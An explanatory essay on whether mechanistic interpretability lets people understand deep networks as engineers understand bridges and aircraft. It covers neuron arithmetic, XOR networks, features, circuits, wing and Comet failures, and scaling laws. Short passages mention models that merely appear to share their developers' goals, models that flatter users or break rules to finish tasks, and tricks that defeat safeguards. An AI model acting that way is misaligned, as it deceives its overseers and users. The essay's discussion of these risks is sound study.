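# Does interpretability bring the understanding of deep networks up to the standard of engineered systems?

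## Deep networks and the claim that nobody understands them

A deep network is a computer program made of many layers of simple numerical units, and its behaviour comes from training on examples, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Some deep networks run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and others recognise images or predict the structure of proteins. Their makers know how to produce them and can measure how well they do a task, but mostly cannot explain how a given network does it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the parts inside a trained network do and how they affect one another. Engineers can usually predict how a bridge, an aircraft or an ordinary program will behave, and explain its failures. How close interpretability has brought deep networks to that standard is disputed.

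### How a network computes

The smallest part of a network is the neuron, which shares little with the brain cell except the name. It takes in some numbers and puts out one. Stanford University's *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives the recipe: multiply each input by a number of its own (its weight), add up the results, add one more constant (the bias), and pass the total through a simple function. In symbols, with inputs x, weights w, bias b and function f:

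z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

a = f(z)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. In the slides' example, the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the bias is 0.5 and the inputs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The total is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87, which a function that maps every number into the range from 0 to 1 turns into 0.70. A simpler and very common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function such as these, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, so the extra layers would add nothing.

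Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. The number of layers is the network's depth, and "deep" means only that there are many. According to lecture notes from Columbia University, the layers between input and output are called "hidden" because nobody knows beforehand what their units should compute, and training has to find it out.

A very small network shows what this means in practice. The task is to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function XOR, and it is a standard classroom exercise; the University of Waterloo sets it for a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Cinar and Gaussier (2017) teach it with ReLU neurons, following the textbook *Deep Learning*. These weights solve it:

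h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A reader can check every step by hand, because the whole network is nine numbers (six weights and three biases, two of the biases being zero). The arithmetic is complete and correct, but it doesn't explain why the output comes out right. Somebody has to find the explanation, which is easy here. The first hidden neuron counts how many inputs are on, and the second comes on only when both are. The output neuron subtracts twice the second neuron's value from the first's, so the output is zero when both inputs are on.

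The right answers do not show which explanation is true, either. A second network, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂, gives the same four outputs without counting anything. Each of its hidden neurons detects one of the two cases in which the inputs differ. If the inputs are 2 and 0, which are outside the exercise, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 2. Someone who had seen only the four test cases would have had no basis for predicting either output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the same problem in large models: two of them can behave identically on a test while one relies on a sound method and the other on a brittle shortcut.

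### Where the weights come from

A person could choose the weights in the example, but a useful network has far too many, so a training program finds them through a long series of small corrections. Suppose the last weight in the first network were −1.5 instead of −2. For two inputs of 1, the network would then output 0.5, where the right answer is 0. The training program calculates which direction of change would reduce the error and moves the weight slightly that way, for instance to −1.6, which lowers the output to 0.4. If every correction removes a fifth of the remaining error, twenty corrections bring the output below 0.01. Real training adjusts all the weights together. The general method of repeatedly adjusting weights in the direction that reduces the error is called gradient descent, and the procedure that calculates how much each weight contributed to the error is called back-propagation.

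This procedure is defined only in terms of the size of the error, with no mention of counting or of cases in which the inputs differ. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, learns in much the same way from enormous quantities of text. The input is a passage, the right answer is the next word or piece of a word, and the corrections adjust billions of weights. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise says that people design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge.

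Most language models share one layout, the transformer, and its main features matter for any attempt to look inside. Each layer of a transformer has two components. The attention component moves information between positions in the text, so that a pronoun late in a sentence can draw on a name near the start. The other component is an ordinary block of neurons like those above, which works on each position separately. Neither replaces what came before. Both add their output to a running list of numbers, the residual stream, so that, leaving aside some rescaling,

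activations after layer n = the input's own numbers + everything the attention and neuron blocks have added up to layer n.

Because the network adds its components' contributions together, a researcher can separate one component's contribution from the rest. Much interpretability work on language models starts from this fact.

### Grown, not built

In ordinary software, someone wrote each rule for a reason. A programmer who wanted the two-input task would write a single line, "output 1 if the inputs differ", which would need no further explanation. Large programs do surprise their programmers, but an engineer looking for a fault can usually work out why each line is there. The same can be true of a program full of numbers. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page written in part by the AI-risk campaigner Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of Deep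 Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. According to the page, Deep Blue's engineers could have stated the full meaning of every number in it and predicted with some confidence what changing that number would do.

Networks are often contrasted with engineered systems by saying that they are "grown, not built". Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), compares producing one to raising a tomato plant. The gardener has planted the seed, watered and weeded, but still has no idea how the plant works. The comparison is right about the lack of understanding but misleading about access, because a gardener cannot read the state of every cell, whereas a network's owner can record every activation at every step. In a March 2025 article on research at the AI company Anthropic, TIME noted that every computational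 step can be inspected, but that the engineers who train these models still do not really know how they write a poem or a recipe.

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the best-known statement of the problem in *The Urgency of Interpretability*: "this lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He meant that language models differ in kind from earlier software. A video-game character speaks a line because somebody programmed it to, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another or made a mistake. Amodei traced several practical problems to this. Developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour they cannot predict, and they discover the tricks that defeat a model's safeguards only by trying them. They also cannot put firm limits on a model's errors, which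 keeps it out of some safety-critical uses. A legal requirement to explain each decision, as with mortgages, can rule out using a model altogether.

The claim that this lack of understanding is "unprecedented" needs qualifying. Amodei concedes in a footnote that people understand many systems, such as economies and snowflakes, in principle but not in detail. Steam engines also ran for about a century before thermodynamics explained them. But their builders chose each valve and piston for a purpose, whereas the builders of a deep network design its layers and training but not the method that the trained network ends up using.

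In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President in a briefing, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models. According to If Anyone Builds It, Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and a partner at the firm later acknowledged that it was not true. The same page quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who has done much to develop the field's methods, as calling it "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

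The makers of a deep network do completely understand its layout, training procedure and arithmetic, so "nobody understands them" is too strong if taken literally. But they lack an explanation at a useful level. If Anyone Builds It compares this to explaining a car's differential, the mechanism that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Anyone who asks how it works wants to hear about gears, and an answer in terms of quantum fields would be true but unhelpful. Describing a deep network by its weights is unhelpful in the same way, and researchers are still looking for a higher-level explanation.

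### Mechanistic interpretability, features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability explains a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts and their effects on one another. Barez and colleagues require such work to examine the inside of the network, not only the relation between inputs and outputs, and to support claims about cause. The second condition calls for experiments in which a researcher removes a component, or changes its activation, and checks whether the behaviour changes as the proposed explanation implies. In the small XOR network, holding the second hidden neuron at zero changes the output for two inputs of 1 from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three outputs the same, as expected if that neuron's job is to detect "both on".

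A feature is a property of the input, or of the network's own processing, that the network represents internally. "Both on" is a feature of the XOR network, represented by a single neuron. In large models a feature is more often a pattern across many neurons. Barez and colleagues say that a candidate feature's strength should correlate with the presence of the concept, and that changing the feature should change the behaviour associated with the concept. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they artificially increased its strength, the model mentioned the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant to the question. A network may well have features that no language has a word for, but most research so far concerns features that people can recognise.

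A feature is something the network represents. A circuit is a set of features or units, together with the connections through which they carry out one computation. Amodei gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" leads to Austin. This account is much closer to a description of gears than a list of weights is, because it names an intermediate step that a researcher can test by interfering with it.

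### The argument for a lasting gap

The pessimistic case fits into four premises and a conclusion.

1. Engineers can forecast and explain the systems they build, and can also change them on purpose and set bounds on what they will do.
2. The makers of deep networks cannot do these things to the same degree.
3. Interpretability has so far explained only parts of deep networks.
4. The explained parts do not yet amount to an understanding of the whole.

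Therefore the gap between deep networks and engineered systems remains.

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) comes close to stating the first two premises. The paper says that engineers can design, assess and repair a car from the specifications of its components, but that a network cannot easily be broken down into identifiable components, so nobody can reason about its safety the way they can about a car's. The third premise is the least controversial, since the people who produce the explanations usually say themselves that they are partial. Anthropic said in 2025 that its circuit-tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts.

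Most of the disagreement is about the fourth. It could be true simply because researchers have not yet explained enough parts, but there could also be a deeper reason. Barez and colleagues point out that an analysis may identify a real pathway, such as a block of neurons that retrieves facts about Paris, and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article for AI Frontiers. They class AI models as complex systems, in which countless weak connections between huge numbers of components produce properties that a smaller collection of the same components would not have. They observe that few psychologists try to explain what a person does by adding up the contribution of every neuron.

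The XOR network is a small example of the difficulty. A person can know exactly what both hidden neurons do and still not know what the network is for. The network detects "exactly one" when its final weight is −2, but it detects "at least one" if that weight is changed to −1 and the hidden neurons stay the same.

The conclusion is about the present, so a person can accept it and still expect the gap to close. Optimists reply to the fourth premise that the parts do add up, because each feature or circuit is a piece of a mechanistic description of the whole network that humans can understand. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the belief that such a description exists as the guiding belief of mechanistic interpretability. OpenAI's researchers find some encouragement for it in small language models that they trained with nearly all the weights at zero. They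 isolated circuits in these models that were both understandable and sufficient for simple tasks, and they think there may be "a tractable path" from there to larger systems.

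## What engineers can do with a system they understand

The first premise of the argument for a lasting gap is that engineers can predict what a system will do, explain what it has done, change it on purpose and set bounds on it. People who say they understand a machine often mean only one or two of these abilities, and engineers do not always have all four. The comparison with deep networks is fair only if the standard is clear and bridges and aircraft actually meet it.

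### Four tests of understanding

Each ability corresponds to a test that a system's makers can pass or fail.

1. Forecast before operation: before the system runs in stated conditions, somebody says what it will do and how large the error may be, and turns out to be right.
2. Explanation after the event: once the system has done something, somebody names the cause and has evidence that the behaviour comes and goes with that cause.
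3. Targeted change: somebody alters a chosen part, one behaviour changes as intended, and the rest stays as it was.
4. A bound on what the system can do: somebody establishes that the system will stay within certain limits in every condition from a stated range, including conditions that nobody has tried.

A forecast concerns one condition at a time, whereas a bound covers a whole range at once. In symbols, let f(x) be what the system does in condition x, R the stated range of conditions and S the set of acceptable results. A bound is then the claim that

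f(x) is in S for every x in R.

The XOR network that counts its inputs is small enough for us to prove a bound on its output. Suppose that each input can take any value from 0 to 1, and let s be their sum. If s is at most 1, the second hidden neuron stays at zero and the output is s. If s is more than 1, the output is s − 2(s − 1), which equals 2 − s. In both cases the output lies between 0 and 1, so the bound holds for infinitely many pairs of inputs that nobody has run. It does not necessarily hold outside that range. For example, two inputs of 3 give an output of −4.

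A forecast based only on past behaviour is reliable only to the extent that the new conditions resemble the old ones, as the two XOR networks showed.

People often pass one test and fail another. Geologists can say which fault slipped in an earthquake, but they could not have predicted the date. Doctors used aspirin against pain for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it works. A fuse limits the current in a circuit even though nobody knows what the household will plug in. A forecaster who is right 99 times out of 100 may have no idea how bad the one error could be.

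### Algorithm, implementation and run

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), distinguishes three kinds of knowledge a person can have of a computer system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data.

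Creel argues that a person can know a program's algorithm, its implementation or what happened in a particular run without knowing the other two. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, knew which function they wanted to calculate but did not fully know how their software implemented it. When they compared results from two standard software packages, they found coding errors that their field had not noticed. In telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can flip individual bits and corrupt the data. The algorithm and the code may both be faultless in such a case, so only knowledge of the particular run will reveal the problem.

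The makers of a deep network know the learning algorithm because they wrote it. But Creel points out that training produces a second algorithm, which they don't know. They can read every weight and, at least in a smaller network, follow an image through the layers neuron by neuron, but that doesn't tell them why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. A diagram of the parts would help with ordinary software, but Creel thinks it isn't enough when the parts are tiny, simple and very numerous.

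Engineers are in the best position to understand an individual run, since they can record every activation. But the record may leave out something important about the data. Google researchers once generated pictures that fitted an image network's "dumbbell" category as closely as possible, and the dumbbells had arms attached. The training pictures probably included few or no dumbbells without someone lifting them. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency, because it revealed a feature of the training data that would have been hard to guess from the network's correct answers. She adds that researchers usually deal with such a fault by retraining the network, for instance on pictures of dumbbells without arms, because they can't easily tell which neurons to alter.

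Programmers normally start with the algorithm, though they sometimes lose track of what happened in a particular run. Mechanistic interpretability is largely the attempt to find the algorithm in a deep network, whose makers start with a full record of the run but don't know the algorithm behind it.

### Forecasting where a wing will break

Aircraft makers publicly test their forecasts of how much load a wing can bear. Engineers first calculate the limit load, the greatest load they expect in service. According to Sieker (2012), in *QF 32 and the Airbus A380*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, European rules for large airliners include manoeuvres at 2.5 times the force of gravity. The structure must also bear the ultimate load, usually 1.5 times the limit load, or 3.75 times the force of gravity for such a manoeuvre. The manufacturer bends a wing in a rig with hydraulic jacks until it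 has carried the ultimate load, and often until it breaks.

The wings of the Boeing 777 broke at 1.54 times the limit load, according to the caption of Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*. ATWOnline's *Other News* (2006) reported that the Airbus A380's wings broke in February 2006 as the load was being raised from 1.45 to 1.5 times the limit. HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* put the failure 3.3% below the 1.5 target, or at about 1.45 times the limit. Both A380 wings cracked at the same moment, at a point between the engines, with their tips more than 24 feet above the normal position.

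Airbus had therefore made a wrong forecast, and its wing had missed a legal requirement, though by very little. According to AINonline's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006), the computer model of the structure was accurate enough to estimate the point of failure to within 3%, and earlier efforts to save weight may have left no room for error. The 777's result is impressive for a similar reason. A wing that held until 250% would have been safe, but its designers would have added a great deal of metal without knowing they didn't need it.

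The factor of 1.5 turns an approximate forecast into a usable bound. If the true strength falls short of the predicted strength by a fraction e, the wing still carries the greatest expected load as long as

1.5 × (1 − e) ≥ 1,

so e can be as large as one third. Airbus's error was about a tenth of that. The A380 failed its test, and yet the tested wing carried 45% more than anything its designers expected it to meet.

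Engineers can sometimes predict where a structure will fail, as well as the load that will break it. When Boeing broke a 787 wing box in a test, a company vice-president told FlightGlobal that it had failed where the engineers expected. Predicting both is better evidence of understanding than predicting the load alone, because two errors in a calculation can cancel and give the right load, but they are unlikely to also give the right location.

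Because Airbus knew where the A380's wing had ruptured, it could also fix the problem without designing a new wing. Kingsley-Jones reported in Flight International that Airbus began adding a small strengthening package to finished wings while it studied the rupture. For later aircraft, it planned to machine the extra strength into the components themselves. The European regulator had seen the analysis and approved the approach, but had not yet approved the modifications.

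None of this settled how the wing would age. Inspectors later found cracks in the A380's spars, the long beams that carry most of the load in flight. As findings came in, the European regulator cut the age at which airlines must first inspect the outer rear spar from 15 years to 12.5 and then to 11.5 (EASA, 2024). In mid-2026 it ordered emergency inspections of 16 aircraft. Falzon and Brown (2026), in *Deciphering the engineering evidence around the A380 wing cracks*, note that Airbus reportedly traced some of the faster cracking to hydrogen that made the metal brittle while aircraft were in long storage. The cracking is not yet fully explained. The makers of a well-understood aircraft did not foresee what long storage would do to it, and airlines found the cracks because they inspect on the assumption that such problems will occur.

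### Finding out why the Comets broke up

Metal that survives a single great load may still crack after thousands of ordinary ones, which engineers call fatigue. Boeing's *777 Quality Information* describes a separate fatigue test of the 777, in which a hundred actuators simulated repeated flights for about two years. Aircraft makers learned much of what they know about fatigue in pressurised cabins from the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in scheduled passenger service. Two Comets broke up in 1954, one near Elba on 10 January and the other near Naples on 8 April, killing 56 people in total.

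De Havilland had been careful. The inquiry's report, the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), gives the working pressure difference between the cabin and the outside air, P, as about 8¼ pounds per square inch. The rules required a cabin designed for 2P, but De Havilland designed for 2½P and tested to 2P. The company and the regulator both believed that a cabin that survived 2P undamaged would not fail from fatigue at P. In 1953 the company also pressurised a test section 18,000 times before a crack opened at the corner of a window. It expected each aircraft to make about 10,000 flights, so the margin looked ample. The Comet lost near Elba had made 1,290 pressurised flights, and the one lost near Naples had made 900.

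The first attempt to explain the Elba accident failed. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator listed everything that might have gone wrong, including vibrating control surfaces, gusts, fatigue in the wing, weak window panels and engine fire, and thought fire the most likely. Engineers modified the aircraft to deal with the suspected causes, and Comets returned to service on 23 March. The Naples accident happened sixteen days later. The committee had listed plausible causes, but nobody had shown that any of them had brought down the aircraft.

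The Royal Aircraft Establishment, the British government's aviation laboratory, then took over. Its director, Arnold Hall, ordered a test of a whole cabin rather than a section. His staff put Comet G-ALYU in a tank, filled both with water, and repeatedly pumped more into the cabin to imitate the pressure of a flight. They used water because it hardly compresses. A cabin full of air would have burst like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. G-ALYU had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After 1,830 more simulated flights in the tank, 3,060 in all, the cabin split from the corner of a window. Algae had discoloured part of the fracture, which meant that the crack had been there for several cycles before it spread. From strain gauges on a matching window, the investigators concluded that the stress at the corner was probably above 40,000 pounds per square inch, well over what the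 designers had believed.

The tank test showed that a Comet could fail in this way, but investigators needed the wreckage of the Elba aircraft to find out whether it had. They built wooden models that broke at the suspected place and released them from a balloon, and the pieces fell in the pattern that the damage had suggested. According to the FAA's case history, *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, this work also gave the Navy a new area to search, and within hours it recovered the piece of cabin roof where the break had begun, which bore the marks of fatigue.

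The FAA attributes the test section's 18,000 pressurisations to de Havilland's use of the same section for strength and fatigue tests. Taking it to 2P had stretched the metal at the window corners beyond its elastic limit, which made it more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in service had gone through that, so the test section resisted fatigue better than the aircraft the company sold. From 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

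The explanation was convincing but not exact. A senior engineer at the laboratory estimated that 3,060 flights in the tank might equal about 2,500 in practice, because the tank left out some sources of wear. Even 2,500 is almost twice the number of flights the Elba aircraft made. Cabins of the same design also vary in how long they last. The laboratory declined to give a definite opinion on the Naples accident, from which it had very little wreckage. Investigators can therefore pass the test of explanation without being able to predict the flight on which a cabin will burst.

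### Systems that surprised their makers

London's Millennium Bridge is a harder case for the premise, because nothing in it was weak or worn out. The footbridge opened in June 2000, swayed alarmingly from side to side under the first crowds and closed two days later. Its engineers had missed a feedback between the deck and the people on it. When a deck moves sideways, walkers adjust their steps to keep their balance, and in doing so they push it further. To a rough approximation each walker adds a push proportional to the deck's sideways speed, and the structure's own damping resists in proportion to the same speed. If k is the push per walker, c the damping and N the number of walkers, the sway dies away while

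N × k < c

and grows once N × k is larger than c. Hence a bridge could be steady with a modest crowd and become unusable with a slightly bigger one.

The engineers worked this out from tests with volunteers walking on the bridge. The inequality also showed that increasing c would fix the problem, so they fitted dampers, which absorb the energy of the movement, and the bridge reopened in 2002. The designers hadn't predicted the sway, but afterwards they explained it, stopped it and could say how large a crowd the repaired bridge would tolerate. A wrong prediction doesn't show that engineers misunderstand a system, provided they can find what they missed and correct it.

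Steam engines fit the premise less well. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of what such engines can do in 1824, and the laws of thermodynamics took shape around 1850. In the meantime builders made great improvements by experiment. John Smeaton, for one, varied the proportions of a small test engine and recorded the results. He and others could forecast roughly how an engine would perform and change it on purpose. What they lacked was a bound. In its modern form, Carnot's result is that no engine can turn more than

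1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

of its heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 100°C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 20°C (293 kelvin), the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. It holds for every design, including those that nobody has built, and no amount of tinkering could have established that. The AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional takes this history as a sign that a science of neural networks may follow their use in the same way.

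People have also written programs that no one fully understands. Creel describes how scientists build up climate models by joining separate models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. Where the joins cause trouble, they add "kludges", patches that make the program work but have no basis in theory. The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, whom she discusses, conclude that it is impossible to work out how much each component of some of these models contributes to the successes and failures of the whole, which is very close to what people say about deep networks.

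Climate models are a counterexample to the premise if it means that engineers can always state the algorithm of the whole system. But somebody wrote the sea-ice module to represent sea ice, and can say which physical processes it includes. The interactions between modules and the patches are what make a climate model hard to understand. Creel attributes much of this difficulty to the model's size and the way code has been added over time, since a smaller program of the same kind would be easier to understand. In a deep network, the individual parts are hard to understand too, because nobody gave them a purpose.

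### Whether hand-built models are any clearer

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, challenges even this. People who distrust deep learning often recommend AI built from logical rules or probabilistic models, saying that a person can read them. Wentworth argues that such models are no more interpretable than deep networks. Suppose a diagram has boxes for "rain", "sprinkler" and "wet grass", arrows from the first two to the third, and a probability for each combination. It looks transparent because the boxes are labeled in English. If the labels were random strings, every calculation would come out the same, but the reader would no longer know what the model is about. Nor does anything in the calculation guarantee that the "rain" box tracks rain. If leaves block the rain gauge feeding the model, the box will still be labeled "rain" but the label will be wrong. Matching internal parts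 to things in the world is the central difficulty with deep networks too, so in Wentworth's view labels only hide the problem.

Lipton (2016) observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a very long list of rules or a very deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a simple weighted sum can be misread. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or a weak immune system. Somebody who read that weight as the effect of vaccination would misunderstand it, even though the model is legible. The Comet's designers made a similar mistake. They calculated the average stress in the area around the window corners, but the cabin failed at the edge, where the stress was much higher.

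Critics have replied that size matters in practice, because people will find a model with five labelled quantities easier to understand than a network that needs five thousand to do the same job. This is true but supports their case only weakly, because a probabilistic model of everything a chatbot knows would itself need an enormous number of parts, most of them unnamed and learned from data.

A stronger reply is that someone is responsible for the labels in a hand-built model. That person decided that a box should stand for rain, connected it to a rain gauge, and can clear the gauge if leaves block it. In a deep network, training produces the parts, and nobody knows in advance whether a given part stands for anything. Wentworth accepts much of this. He extends his complaint to large human-written programs, whose variables also come to mean something other than what their names suggest,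 but he agrees that for systems of equal size the problem is much worse when an automatic process has generated the structure.

Critics add that the builder of a probabilistic model knows its method of inference from the start. Discovering that a deep network was carrying out that method on some huge internal diagram would be a major advance, even if the diagram remained unreadable. Lipton similarly points out that the training of simple linear models provably converges on a unique solution, even with data nobody has seen yet, while modern deep learning has no comparable guarantee.

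Wentworth seems right that a system isn't understandable just because it is expressed in rules and diagrams. But engineered systems have an advantage regardless of notation, because people chose what each part was for and can check whether it still does that job.

### The standard it is fair to ask of networks

Engineers understand their systems in parts, within stated operating limits and with safety margins, and when something fails they have methods that usually find the cause. The first premise is true in this sense, though not if it means that engineers know everything about their systems or are never surprised by them. The argument for a lasting gap requires only this weaker version, so it is still fair to compare deep networks with engineered systems despite the Comet and the Millennium Bridge. Those cases do show that the standard is more modest than people sometimes assume.

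| Test | Fair to ask of a deep network | More than engineers manage |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Correct predictions in stated conditions, with a stated error | No surprises in any conditions |
| Explanation | A cause that investigators can reproduce, and can trace in the case that actually went wrong | The exact moment of failure, or a cause for every failure |
| Targeted change | A repair to a chosen part, with a check for side effects | A repair that is certain to have no side effects |
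| Bound | Limits that hold throughout a stated range, with a margin for error | Limits that hold everywhere and for ever |

The standard should also allow several specialists to understand the network between them, as long as they know how their parts interact. No single person understands every part of an airliner.

Society relies on doctors and pilots although nobody can read their brains, and Lipton remarks that humans have none of the kinds of transparency he defines. Some people will therefore think even this too strict. But patients and passengers have long experience of how people fail, and examiners can assume that a pilot who handles one engine fire well will handle a similar one in much the same way. It is much less clear that a deep network's failures follow patterns people know.

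Safety margins are the hardest part of the standard to carry over to deep networks. Aircraft makers can use a factor of 1.5 because load is a single scale, they can estimate the greatest load a wing will meet (the limit load), and a wing that has held 140% of that load will also hold 130% of the same kind of load. Lipton cites experiments in which researchers made image networks misclassify pictures by changing them too slightly for a person to see. For a network like that, good behaviour on one input guarantees little about very similar inputs. A chatbot's users can also type anything, and some try to make it misbehave, so its makers have no obvious equivalent of the limit load. They would first have to specify which inputs the network is meant to handle, and then find a measure, like load for a wing, of how close the network is to failing on those inputs.

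## What can be predicted and explained without looking inside

Nobody can define a limit load for a chatbot, but its makers can forecast its average error very well before they train it. They do this without knowing what happens between the input and the output. To explain a model's unwanted behavior, they can also search training records and transcripts, much as crash investigators search wreckage. Interpretability deserves credit only for what it adds to these methods, so judging it requires knowing what they can already do.

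### Scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers measure its error by the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the right token a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.30. At 20%, the loss would be 1.61.

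*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that loss falls as a power of the computing effort that goes into training. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys later measurements, gives the original formula as

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss and C the computing effort in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is a million billion calculations a second for a whole day, and OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3,600 of them.

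| Computing effort (petaflop-days) | Loss | Equivalent chance for the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.658 | 7% |
| 100 | 2.111 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 1.677 | 19% |

A developer who has trained only the two smaller models can predict the third model's loss before training it. Between the first two models, a hundredfold increase in computing multiplied the loss by 2.111 / 2.658, or 0.7942. If the law holds, another hundredfold increase will do the same, and the third model's loss will be 2.111 × 0.7942 = 1.677. Under the same law, halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing.

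According to the 2026 survey, nearly all studies find an exponent close to 0.05 when they fit this simple formula. It can't hold for ever, because it implies that the loss eventually approaches zero, and no amount of training would let a model guess every word that people write. The 2020 paper identified a point, far beyond the models it had studied, where two of its own equations contradicted each other, and expected its predictions to fail before then. Later researchers often add a constant c for the error that no model can remove:

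L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c

The choice of formula matters more the further one extrapolates. Both formulas start from the same loss of 2.66 at one petaflop-day. With c = 1.7 and b = 0.154, a value the survey reports for the removable part of the loss, the new formula gives 2.17 at 100 petaflop-days, close to the old one's 2.11. At 10,000 petaflop-days, the new formula gives 1.93 and the old one gives 1.68.

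OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a public test of a formula with such a constant. According to the report, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It extrapolated from small models trained by the same method with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss closely matched it. This was a real forecast, made before GPT-4 was in operation, although OpenAI described its accuracy as "high" without giving a figure for the error. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size and the amount of computing used to train it, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

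### From average error to particular abilities

A correct forecast of a model's loss can miss large changes in what the model can do. An ability might matter for only one token in 10,000, such as the crucial step in a certain kind of hacking. If a larger model raises the probability of the correct token in those cases from 1% to 90%, its average loss falls by ln(90) / 10,000, or about 0.00045. That drop is too small to notice on a scaling curve, even though the larger model nearly always succeeds at a step the smaller one almost always failed.

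OpenAI also tried to predict how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs for a test named HumanEval, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. A more basic limitation is that the method needed problems that even the small models solved at least once in a large number of attempts, so it could not predict when an ability they lacked would appear.

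Trends can also reverse. In the Hindsight Neglect task, models judge whether a gamble was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models did worse on it as they grew larger, but GPT-4 did much better. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

Forecasting behaviour is harder still. Whether a model will flatter its users or break rules to finish a task depends on the later stages of its training and on situations its developers may not have imagined. Barez and colleagues warn that standard safety training and adversarial testing are not robust against a model that only appears to share its developers' goals. Both failures discussed below surprised people who were well placed to foresee them. One investigator of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, published a personal essay titled *The Hugging Face attack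 surprised me*.

### A theory of how networks learn

A scaling law is a regularity that people have observed but not explained. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Jamie Simon and thirteen colleagues, argues that a theory of training will explain such regularities. They call it "learning mechanics" because it would treat training as physicists treat a moving body, with the weights as the body's position and the corrections to them as the forces on it. They think the main obstacle is complexity, because researchers can observe the whole of training but can't easily work out the combined effect of billions of interacting updates.

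One of the better-understood results concerns the size of the corrections. Take a single weight w with the loss ½hw², where h measures how sharply the loss curves. Gradient descent with step size η replaces w by

w − ηhw = (1 − ηh) × w

The weight settles at zero only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, so h must be less than 2/η, which is 20 for a step size of 0.1. If h is 15, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5 and the swings shrink, but if h is 25, each step multiplies it by −1.5 and they grow.

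When researchers train a real network using the whole training set for each correction, the curvature in the steepest direction usually rises to about this boundary, 2/η, and stays there. Training doesn't diverge, because the network's loss is not a perfect parabola. The growing swings push the weights toward flatter regions, which lowers the curvature again. Theorists have used this account to predict the weights' path numerically, and experiments closely match their predictions. However, their proofs of why the curvature rises to the boundary cover only simplified networks.

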